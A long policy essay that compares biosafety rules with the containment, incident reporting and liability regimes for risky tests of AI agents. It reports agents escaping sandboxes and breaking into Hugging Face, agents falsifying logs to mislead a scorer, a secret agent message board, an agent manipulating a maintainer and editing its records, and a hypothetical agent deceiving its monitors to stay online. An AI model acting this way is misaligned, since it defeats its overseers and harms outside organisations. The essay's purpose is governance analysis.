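AI agents have a partial equivalent of the weakened organism. An agent that runs commands on a stranger's computer usually still depends on a model running on the developer's chips, so cutting the connection between them stops the agent, though not any code it has left behind. This protection would disappear if the agent copied the model's weights to chips it controlled. Using a weaker model is less helpful, because a capability test needs the model at full strength. Biologists could weaken their bacteria because the bacteria were mostly tools for studying genes.

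The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976. Laboratories now use four biosafety levels, summarised in You On AI Field Guide's *Biosafety Levels*. Level 1 is ordinary laboratory practice, for microbes that do not make healthy adults ill. Level 2 adds protective clothing and safety cabinets. Level 3, for agents that can cause serious disease when inhaled, adds controlled entry and ventilated rooms. Level 4, for the most dangerous agents, adds sealed suits supplied with air.

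A local biosafety committee decides which containment level an experiment needs. In August 2026, NIH proposed a replacement for its guidelines. Under the draft, set out in *Request for Comment* (2026), a committee would have at least five members, including two from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. Members could not review their own projects, approvals would last at most three years, and the committee would have to publish its minutes.

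NIH had to set the minimum containment for any new kind of agent that the national biosafety manual does not classify before the committee could approve work with it. The committee also could not relax containment for the more dangerous agents without NIH's permission, and it would have to support its request with evidence, such as data showing that a modified virus had lost some of its function.

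### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the disputed kind makes a pathogen deadlier or better at spreading. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. The argument that followed led the US government to stop new funding in October 2014 for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals.

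The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals before funding them. In February 2022 the government asked its biosecurity advisory board to evaluate that framework (NSABB 2023). The board's draft recommendations extended review beyond pathogens with high death rates because, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) explained in the New York Times, Covid kills a small share of the people it infects but is so contagious that it did enormous damage.

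A new policy in May 2024 subjected more experiments to special review, though it was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). NIH (2025) planned to apply the policy from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that paused dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. In June NIH announced that it would suspend or terminate funding for the affected projects and accept no requests for exceptions.

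The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than ten months after it was due. It bans federal funding for research on a biological agent if the research could cause serious harm to society and seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new hosts. The ban covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

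Research that might produce one of these outcomes goes to a single independent review body, which advises the funding agency. If a funded project may have included banned research, the lead researcher must stop the work immediately and report it within 24 hours. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say the policy does not cover their work.

The policy required the review body to be set up by 18 October 2026 and the agencies' guidance to be ready by 17 November. Flagged projects stay paused until both are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In early December, neither appeared to have been announced. Lipsitch is less happy with this policy than with the last one. He thinks it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", as SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen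 Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports.

### Accidents and the limits of funding rules

Biology's safeguards fail fairly often. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually minor. National figures are hard to find, and NIH's draft would create a centre to collect and analyse reports of accidents and near misses.

A few accidents have been serious. In 2004 researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, and the outbreak infected nine people and killed one. Chinese investigators blamed a batch of virus that staff had wrongly believed to be inactivated. Because of that belief, staff had moved the virus to a less protected laboratory, so a high biosafety level would not have prevented the outbreak. Anthropic and Irregular were similarly mistaken in believing that their test machines were offline.

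Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, lists the main US federal oversight mechanisms and finds that all but one apply only to federally funded research. The exception is the Select Agent Program, which requires anyone in the country who holds certain dangerous pathogens or toxins to register. The manual that describes the biosafety levels is guidance and has no legal force of its own.

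In 2022, Boston University researchers combined parts of two coronavirus strains, and critics asked why no federal panel had reviewed the plan. University officials said the study fell outside the rules because it had no federal funding, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The 2026 policy narrows this gap by requiring institutions that receive federal money to report their privately funded work of this kind each year. But according to the policy, stopping all such research would take a new law.

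A copy of this system would have little power over AI developers, who get most of their money from investors and customers. Governments would need other leverage, such as licences or conditions on public contracts.

### A scale for AI experiments

Some AI companies already use graded protections. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which are based on biosafety levels, require stronger protection as a model's abilities grow. Precision matters more at the higher level, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found detailed containment requirements for Anthropic's level 2 and mostly general aims and examples for level 3. The levels also grade the model, although the danger of a test depends on what the team does with the model.

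*Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI* suggests that a US agency could gather experts to write an AI equivalent of the biosafety manual, and that this manual may need legal force. It could grade each experiment on three factors. The scale below is an illustration, and no regulator or developer uses it.

| Points | Model's ability | Safeguards removed | Connection to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
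| 0 | Rarely escapes a flawed container | None | Every tool is imitated |
| 1 | Often escapes a flawed container | Filters and monitoring | Real software in a sealed network |
| 2 | Nearly always escapes one, or finds new flaws in working systems | Trained refusals too, or the team has trained the model to misbehave | Any live link to outsiders |

The team adds up the points. If the total is 0 to 2, the team's own checks are enough. At 3 or 4, somebody outside the team must confirm the isolation just before the run, and a monitor must be able to stop it. At 5 or 6, an independent body must also approve the experiment in advance.

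Three studies from 2026 would score as follows.

| Study | Ability | Safeguards | Connection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model trained on defective tasks | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Irregular's test of Mythos 5, as planned | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Irregular's test of Mythos 5, as run | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| UK AISI's July test | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The ability scores are estimates. Anthropic's retrained model was in the same class as Claude Opus, and Opus 4.5 escaped in about half its attempts on UK AISI's escape benchmark. Mythos 5 gets the top score because an earlier Mythos model had saturated that benchmark.

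As planned, Irregular's test would have needed an outside check of its isolation. The checker could easily have found the open connection, and the companies would then have had to close it or seek approval for a test scoring 5. UK AISI's test also scored 5, but its connection was intentional, so inspecting the settings would have revealed no mistake. It needed a reviewer who would question the purpose of the connection, and even that reviewer might have approved the test, since the institute's own experts had judged the risk acceptable.

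Adding points is crude. The scale doesn't account for how many runs the team plans or whether the task can be solved, although both affected the incidents of 2026. It also covers only the run, not what remains afterwards. Anthropic's retrained model scores 3 in its imitated world, but connecting the same model to the internet would raise its score to 5, so whoever stores the weights needs to know how the team made them.

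### Differences between a virus and an agent

Unlike a pathogen, an AI agent may search for ways out of containment, including any that people have left open, and it can raise its own score during a run. OpenAI's hacking test would have scored 1 for connection when it began, and its agents raised that to 2. A containment standard for AI therefore needs revising whenever models improve, which in 2026 meant every few months. Biologists can leave the requirements for a familiar germ unchanged for years, because a filter that stops a virus this year will stop the same virus next year.

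Software is also easier to copy than a virus, which needs living hosts and time for each infection. Someone who steals a model's weights can make a perfect copy as fast as the network allows. Running a large model takes many specialised chips, which limits who can use a stolen copy, but a small attack program, such as the harmful code that Mythos 5 published, does not need those chips.

AI researchers have some advantages over virologists. They can stop an agent, restore it to an earlier moment and run it again with one detail changed, as Anthropic did after its incidents. They can also study dangerous behaviour with simulated versions of every tool, whereas a virologist studying whether a virus spreads between ferrets eventually has to test the real virus in live ferrets. AI teams therefore have less excuse for choosing a dangerous set-up when a safe one would answer the question.

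### Choosing containment before the measurement

A graded system assigns containment according to hazard. The committee can look up the hazard of a familiar pathogen, but a team working with a new model has to choose the containment before running the tests that measure the hazard. This matters in practice because some of the most dangerous behaviour can emerge during testing before release, as Axios noted after the Hugging Face break-in.

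Biologists face the same difficulty with modified organisms. NIH is asking whether its risk groups, which classify biological agents by how dangerous they are to people, are still a useful starting point for genetically modified ones.

One answer is to assume the worst until there is evidence against it. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes how Anthropic applied its level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a "precautionary and provisional action", because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Similarly, NIH's draft requires the laboratory to produce the evidence for relaxing containment. On the illustrative scale, every unmeasured model would start with 2 points for ability.

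Literally assuming the worst case, though, means assuming that a model can escape any containment, and no team could safely test such a model. The assumption has to stop at the worst plausible case. One way to define "plausible" comes from the 2026 pathogen policy, under which an experiment "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". This excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The same wording could also supply the threshold still missing from a definition of AI deployment based on effects on outsiders. But it relies on experts' expectations, which can be wrong. Before July, for example, UK AISI's evaluators saw no clear need to tell agents not to deceive people.

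The other answer is to raise exposure in steps. A team first runs the model with every tool simulated, then with real software in a sealed network, then with a recorded copy of the web, and finally, only if the question requires it, with a live connection. The results of each step help justify the next. This avoids the circularity because the first step requires almost no knowledge of the model. If no computer carries out the agent's commands, the agent can't break into anything, however capable it is. People still have to be careful with what it writes.

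Each step gives only limited assurance about the next, because a short run without incidents is weak evidence and the model may detect that the early steps are tests. The largest step is from a recorded web to a live one. The team should therefore decide in advance which results will halt the sequence. GovAI recommends such stop conditions for automated biology laboratories, where software might otherwise continue an experiment that a person would have stopped.

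The steps also have to begin during training, because OpenAI's agents first reached the internet from ordinary training runs. A developer could test the model often enough during training that no version differs much from the last one tested.

The two answers work best together. A team that assumes high ability from the start and relaxes containment only after each step has gone well will sometimes waste its own effort on a harmless model. However, underestimating a model's ability can harm people outside the team.

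### Whether to forbid some studies

Under the 2026 pathogen policy, nobody should do some kinds of research "in any circumstance", because their benefits clearly do not outweigh their risks. This contradicts the assumption behind grading that enough containment can make any experiment acceptable.

The case for a ban is strongest where an accident could be enormous and permanent. Suppose, for illustration, that an experiment has a one in 10,000 chance each year of starting an epidemic that would kill a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, which few research findings could justify. More containment lowers the probability, but after the incidents of 2026 it is hard to trust anybody's estimate of a very small probability. A ban is also less disruptive before a field has laboratories and careers invested in it, which is a reason to ban mirror organisms while nobody can make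 one. Even in that case, scientists disagree about whether to impose a ban yet, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site.

Opponents of a ban reply that it leaves people less prepared for dangers that will arrive anyway. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says the country should invest in safer facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research". Vague bans also stop harmless work. Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Researchers who can't tell what is banned may avoid the whole area.

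The online discussion *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* applies this reply to AI by asking how anyone could test a tool meant to detect a dangerous ability if nobody may build that ability. Without such tests, safety researchers would have to get everything important right the first time.

For capability tests, this reply is stronger in AI than in biology. A virologist who enhances a virus may create a danger that nature would never have produced, whereas a team that tests a finished model measures a danger that the developer has already created, usually for commercial reasons. Banning the test would leave the model just as dangerous and its developer less informed. If a model is too dangerous to test, it makes more sense to ban training it.

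The reply is weaker for studies that make a model worse on purpose, because these do create a new hazard. But a ban on all of them would have ruled out Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, which found a likely cause of real incidents without exposing any outsider. The pathogen policy defines its ban by the outcomes an experiment might produce, which is why researchers struggle to tell what it covers. An AI rule could instead forbid a set-up in which a highly capable model, trained to misbehave or stripped of its refusals, has a live connection to outsiders. That set-up would total 6 on the illustrative scale. An inspector can check most of these conditions without predicting what the model will do.

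Such a ban would restrict research only slightly. Researchers could not observe how the worst model fares against unsuspecting people, but they could still study it in simulation or against a consenting organisation in a sealed network. A stricter critic would object that even a sealed experiment produces weights that somebody might steal. This is a serious objection for the most capable models, since OpenAI's strongest models were still escaping from hardened virtual machines in October.

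The Asilomar conference deferred experiments of that kind until containment improved. Deferral is more flexible than a permanent ban, but it can easily outlast its purpose. The 2014 pause lasted three years, and the one that began in 2025 has lasted 19 months, although the order behind it allowed 120 days for a new policy. The suspended tuberculosis projects depend on a review body and its paperwork, and no laboratory result can end their suspension. A deferral of AI experiments should therefore specify the evidence that would end it, such as the strongest available model failing to escape a sandbox in a long, supervised attempt.

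## Which laws reach research before release

The AI laws that might apply to a dangerous test in December 2026 mostly require developers to describe how they manage risk and to report certain incidents to a government office. None of them bans such tests outright or makes a team ask permission first. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

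| Instrument | Duties before release | Covers a test that goes wrong | Whom to tell, and how soon | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, though coverage of purely internal models is disputed | If it causes a serious incident | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the code) | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
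| California SB 53 | Yes | Rarely | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Rarely | An office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Rarely | The state emergency agency and the attorney general, 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
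| US voluntary framework | Optional tests | No | Nobody | None |

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their penalties apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above that threshold and a smaller share for larger companies, whereas the EU's maximum fine rises with revenue.

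### Duties before anything goes wrong

SB 53 requires large developers to send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the confidential portal through which the state receives these summaries and incident reports.

A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. For example, if a developer committed in its framework to running every hacking test offline, one test with a live connection would be a violation, even if the agent never used the connection. This is probably the most useful duty in the statute for preventing accidents, but it gives developers a reason to keep their commitments few and vague, because those are harder to violate.

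New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Because the rule covers development, the duty starts well before release. But the statement covers only the company's identity, offices, main owners and contacts, not its tests. The Act also exempts accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research on AI models, so a New York university running the mock company would have no duties under it.

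Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed version, which preceded final passage, requires a similar filing and sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day it is missing (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). It also requires large developers to pay for a yearly independent audit from 2028.

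The state laws reach most of the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever the company is based.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, turns these duties into detailed commitments that cover the model's whole life, including development before release. The Commission accepts adherence to the code as a way to show compliance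 with the Act.

The US federal government relies on companies to volunteer for testing. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to test how well advanced models can hack, and the White House completed it by the August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The order let the director of the National Security Agency choose which models to cover. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't check what a participating company agrees to.

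The framework covers models being prepared for release, but the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for release. The commentator Goryachev notes that other federal rules do not require an AI company to report a cyberattack by its own agent. A reporting rule that the US cybersecurity agency was expected to complete in autumn 2026 covers operators of critical infrastructure, but not AI developers.

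### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without authority, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
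- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". It must also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

New York and Illinois copied this definition almost word for word, so a single interpretation of it will largely determine what developers must report in all three states.

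Deception, the fourth item, is the only one that can be reportable without an injury or a disaster. A hacking test that escapes its test environment will usually injure nobody, so whether the developer has to report it depends on that item and its exception for evaluations.

Without the exception, a team that tested whether a model would deceive its monitors might have to report every time it did, and a developer worried about its reputation might stop running such tests. The exception applies only to deception. If a test injures someone because the developer lost control of the model, the developer must report the injury no matter how carefully the team planned the test.

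Whether the exception covers an unplanned event during a planned test depends on what "this behavior" means. The phrase most naturally refers to what comes just before it, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. A test designed to elicit hacking is not designed to elicit such deception, so on this reading the exception would not cover an agent that deceived its developer to escape from a hacking test. Arnold and Llerena (2026) also lean towards this reading in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an article first published by the legal site Lawfare.

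A developer could answer that it removed the model's safeguards to see the model's worst behavior, including deception. The law does not specify who decides what a test was designed to elicit, and it does not require the team to record that purpose beforehand. A dated statement of purpose, written before the first run, would prevent most such disputes.

The exception works worst for tests of deception. Suppose the team behind the mock company tests whether its agent will mislead the program that monitors the ledger. The agent does so, then uses the same trick on the laboratory's real security staff to stay online. The test was designed to elicit this behaviour, so on a literal reading the developer need not report it. A regulator could reply that the agent left the "context" of the evaluation when it deceived the real staff, but the statute does not define that word. The legislature could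 close the gap by limiting the exception to deception whose effects stay within the scope of the test.

The definition also does not cover deception of anyone except the developer. The attempt to manipulate a maintainer in UK AISI's July test would not count as a critical safety incident, because the maintainer did not work for the model's developer. Nor does the definition cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's server without hiding anything from its developer, unless somebody is hurt or the damage is enormous.

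### The Hugging Face intrusion under each law

Suppose all five instruments had been in force in July 2026 and had applied to OpenAI. That month, agents left an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI linked the break-in to the test on 20 July.

| Instrument | Duty to report the intrusion | Deadline, counting from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Probably | 25 July |
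| California | Arguable | 4 August |
| New York | Arguable | 23 July |
| Illinois | Arguable | 23 July |
| US voluntary framework | No | None |

The intrusion injured nobody and did far less than a billion dollars of damage, so whether the three states' laws cover it depends on whether there was deception. Arnold and Llerena find it possible that the agents deceived OpenAI, but note that the agents may just have used every available means to solve their tasks. Public accounts in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

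OpenAI has since reported that agents sometimes tried to erase or falsify their logs to mislead the automatic scorer. This makes it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive. But a scorer measures whether an agent has succeeded, so OpenAI could reply that misleading it doesn't subvert controls or monitoring.

Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet, because the intrusion fell so far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. The case that it was met is stronger than they acknowledge. The condition concerns what an event demonstrates about risk, and the statute's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions a model that carries out an unsupervised cyberattack or evades its developer's control, both of which OpenAI's agents did. Still, the duty to report applies only if every condition is met, and more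 than one is in doubt, so a company's lawyers could reasonably have advised that it had nothing to report.

New York's deadline can start when a developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion that one has.

A duty to report under EU law is more likely, because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was commercially available that month. The research model had never been on the market and may fall under the Act's exclusion for research, so OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting if only that model had taken part. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market, OpenAI had to report any serious incident involving it. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and the theft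 of private data might meet the last of these. The code is clearer, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks.

Some duties would apply regardless of how a court read the definition. If OpenAI had assessed what the intrusion meant for catastrophic risk, it would have to include the intrusion in its next quarterly summary to each state. It would also have to follow its own framework for managing risks from internal use and avoid misleading statements about how well it had done so.

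None of the five instruments would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face. The reports go to government offices, and the state laws exempt them from public-records requests. California is due to publish anonymised totals from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. A confidential report would therefore not have prompted Anthropic to search its own records, whereas OpenAI's public statement did. Goryachev says that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, first asked OpenAI to share the agents' records voluntarily. Eight days later, Delangue was calling for mandatory disclosure across the industry.

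### The case for wider reporting

Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that the state laws require a report only after it is established that a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, even though the government is supposed to learn this from the report. They would require a report for any loss of control or deception, but also for events that were unexpected, revealed advanced ability in areas such as hacking or biology, or exposed a failure of safety or security.

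They also want laws to apply to more than deployed models and to give governments information about models that only the developer uses, which tend to be the most capable and may have the fewest safeguards. SB 53 already does part of this. Its findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", but its reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use.

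A report on California's form includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether internal use was involved. Arnold and Llerena list what they would have wanted to know in July: how strong the sandbox was, which prompts and incentives the agents had, how long detection took, and whether anything similar had happened before. OpenAI answered many of these questions in its August technical report. It answered the last by describing the message board that agents had built in May. OpenAI could have legally left the message board out of a short statement filed in July.

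Wide reporting could overwhelm a small state office with trivial faults. Anthropic alone found various misconfigurations when it searched its tests, and few of them would interest a regulator. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law can require more reports if they are short and easy to file, and that developers could combine and anonymise minor ones. They would let agencies adjust the categories as some kinds of event become familiar. They also suggest a simple notice at first, with details later, so that staff who are still trying to stop an agent don't have to break off to write a report.

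OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all disclosed their incidents within about a week of finding them, so in those three cases the system worked without a mandate. But voluntary disclosure exposes open companies to more criticism than secretive ones, which over time teaches companies to say less. In August, Arnold called voluntary reports insufficient in a statement published by LawAI (2026), and asked for mandatory reporting backed by a power to investigate.

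Arnold and Llerena are also right that information can fail to reach the federal government. California and Illinois expressly allow officials to send it incident reports, but do not expressly allow them to send the summaries about internal use, where an early warning about an unreleased model would most likely appear. New York's office may share both.

### Who is responsible for what an agent does

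Laws against computer break-ins require intent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, the person must intend to secure access and know that it is unauthorised. An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't commit either offence, so a prosecutor has to show that somebody who built, ran or supervised it had the required intent.

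Intentional access would be difficult to prove in the cases of 2026. The staff who ran the tests wanted the agents to break into imitation computers. In Anthropic's case, neither the company nor Irregular knew that the machines were online. OpenAI's position is weaker, because some of its staff knew in May that agents had reached the internet. But knowing that an agent can get online is different from intending it to enter Hugging Face's servers. Even gross carelessness about where an agent might go does not amount to intentional access.

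The legal position would change if staff learned that an agent was inside a real company's system and let it carry on, because they would then be choosing to continue access they knew was unauthorised. Researchers therefore have a strong legal reason to stop a run as soon as they suspect that a target is real.

The agent's own beliefs matter less. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that analysed the incidents in August, thinks an agent's awareness that it was dealing with real systems could affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, but does not by itself settle any legal test of intent. That seems right, because a court can infer nothing about an operator's intention from the agent's beliefs unless the operator was reading the agent's reasoning at the time.

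A victim has better prospects in a civil court, where some claims do not require intent. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that breach of contract may be the most immediate claim where an agent violates a platform's terms. GitHub confirmed such a violation in UK AISI's case. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so Hugging Face might be able to rely on its terms of service. The organisations that Anthropic's models entered had no contract with Anthropic.

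They could claim negligence instead, by showing that a developer failed to take reasonable care and caused harm it should have foreseen. OpenAI's warnings from May and June would help Hugging Face make that case. After July 2026, other developers would also struggle to call an escape from a hacking test unforeseeable. However, American courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial loss, so a company that lost a week of staff time to an intrusion might recover little. The maintainer whom UK AISI's agent tried to manipulate would have even less to claim, because the maintainer refused the change.

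Responsibility may also be shared. In Anthropic's case, a court might have to divide it between the developer and Irregular. New York's Act expressly lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible. Neither that Act nor Illinois's lets victims sue over violations of the duties it creates, but both leave claims under other laws intact.

All these claims depend on records. After UK AISI's agent edited its earlier activity, the GitHub record was no longer a reliable account of what it had done. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to pick one important task an agent does and check whether they could identify its instructions, credentials, outside contacts and approvals from the records alone. A developer that can't establish these details may be unable to defend itself, even if it took reasonable care.

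### Good-faith research and safe harbours

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of system safer.

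The policy would suit a researcher who probes a company's AI agent for weaknesses and reports them. It fits the incidents of 2026 poorly, because nobody at OpenAI was trying to test or improve Hugging Face's security. OpenAI was trying to measure a model, and Hugging Face was not supposed to be involved. A prosecutor might still sympathise with a team that took great care over containment. But the policy is only guidance for federal prosecutors. It gives a defendant no defence in court and does not bind state prosecutors or stop a victim from suing.

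Researchers have therefore asked for safe harbours, which are promises or laws that protect people who follow certain rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue outside researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. This would protect independent researchers from developers, but protecting people outside the company from a developer's own tests is a separate problem.

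A safe harbour for escaped tests would be more contentious. A panel in Washington discussed both liability for crimes committed by AI agents and liability safe harbours in August 2026, according to CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*. The argument in favour is that a developer that searches its records should not be worse off than one that never looks. Anthropic found break-ins that the victims had not noticed, and the threat of large fines might discourage other companies from reading their transcripts. The argument against is that the victims would bear the losses from research they never agreed to.

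A law could treat public penalties separately from private compensation. It could reduce the fines for a developer that had followed recognised containment practices, reported the accident promptly and helped the victims recover, while still letting victims claim for their losses. Developers would still have a reason to look for failures, and those who benefit from the research would pay for its accidents.

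### Bills pending in December 2026

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their most advanced systems and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a slowdown or a shutdown. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company under such an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, which would help investigators.

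The bill probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which its sponsors cited. It excludes from covered incidents anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The exclusion applies to every kind of incident, including unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage, whereas SB 53's exception applies to only one kind. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which hardly describes an agent on the public internet. But it does not define "other structured testing", so a developer could rely on that phrase instead.

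The revenue test creates another gap. It requires a company to have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A strict reading would exclude most new models in the year of their release, when people know least about them. The Department could correct this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

Critics have mostly objected to the shutdown power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says the catch is that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. A company could appeal to a federal court, but asking the Department to reconsider would not suspend the order. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem of customers whose businesses depend on a model that suddenly stops. The bill directs the Department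 to consider moving such operations to backup systems or an earlier version. Neither objection matters much for a research model with no customers, the kind of system the bill leaves out.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. House Democrats have elected Lieu to their leadership, which should help a second attempt.

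Moran had introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, before the intrusion. It would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would regulate advanced AI at the federal level. As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include incident reporting and audits.

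Lieu objects to treating federal rules as a ceiling. The three states already use the same definition, and a developer could meet all three states' deadlines by meeting the shortest. This weakens the strongest argument for a ceiling, which is that three state deadlines and a European one are a burden during an emergency. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would keep more protective state laws and override only weaker ones. No bill text had followed by late November.

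Australia's proposals go further, but it has not yet produced a bill. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that on 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory safeguards, including the reporting of security breaches and independent checks of advanced models. The plan contains six duties and a new regulator. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, its security controls would apply during development as well as deployment, so the plan could cover tests run before release.

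The Australian government announced the plan without setting a date for introducing the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). In *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, Mills (2026) expects the legislation in early 2027 and notes that the penalties are still unspecified.

The plan's main weakness is that a test run on servers abroad can reach an Australian website, but an Australian regulator has little power over a developer with no business in the country. The government intends to place the duties on companies that want to operate in Australia, which gives it leverage over OpenAI and its main competitors. It would have much less leverage over a foreign evaluator that sells nothing there, even if that evaluator's test had caused the breach.

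## Who could inspect and investigate

Existing AI laws mostly rely on developers to describe their own tests and report their own accidents. For outsiders to trust these reports, someone else has to check them, which takes three separate jobs. In the mock company, one person would decide beforehand whether the agent may run with a payment tool copied from a working system. Another would inspect the tool just before the run and find the live bank connection. If nobody did either job, an investigator would have to work out afterwards how real money had left the account.

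Approval requires the power to refuse. An investigator mostly needs records, often from people who would rather not hand them over.

| Job | Who does it now | Who might do it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a study beforehand | The organisation that runs it | A review board, an industry body or a public authority |
| Inspecting the test environment | The developer or its evaluator | Outside auditors, or inspectors based inside the company |
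| Investigating after a failure | The organisation that failed, with any outsiders it invites | A body with a legal power to investigate |

### The inquiry at OpenAI

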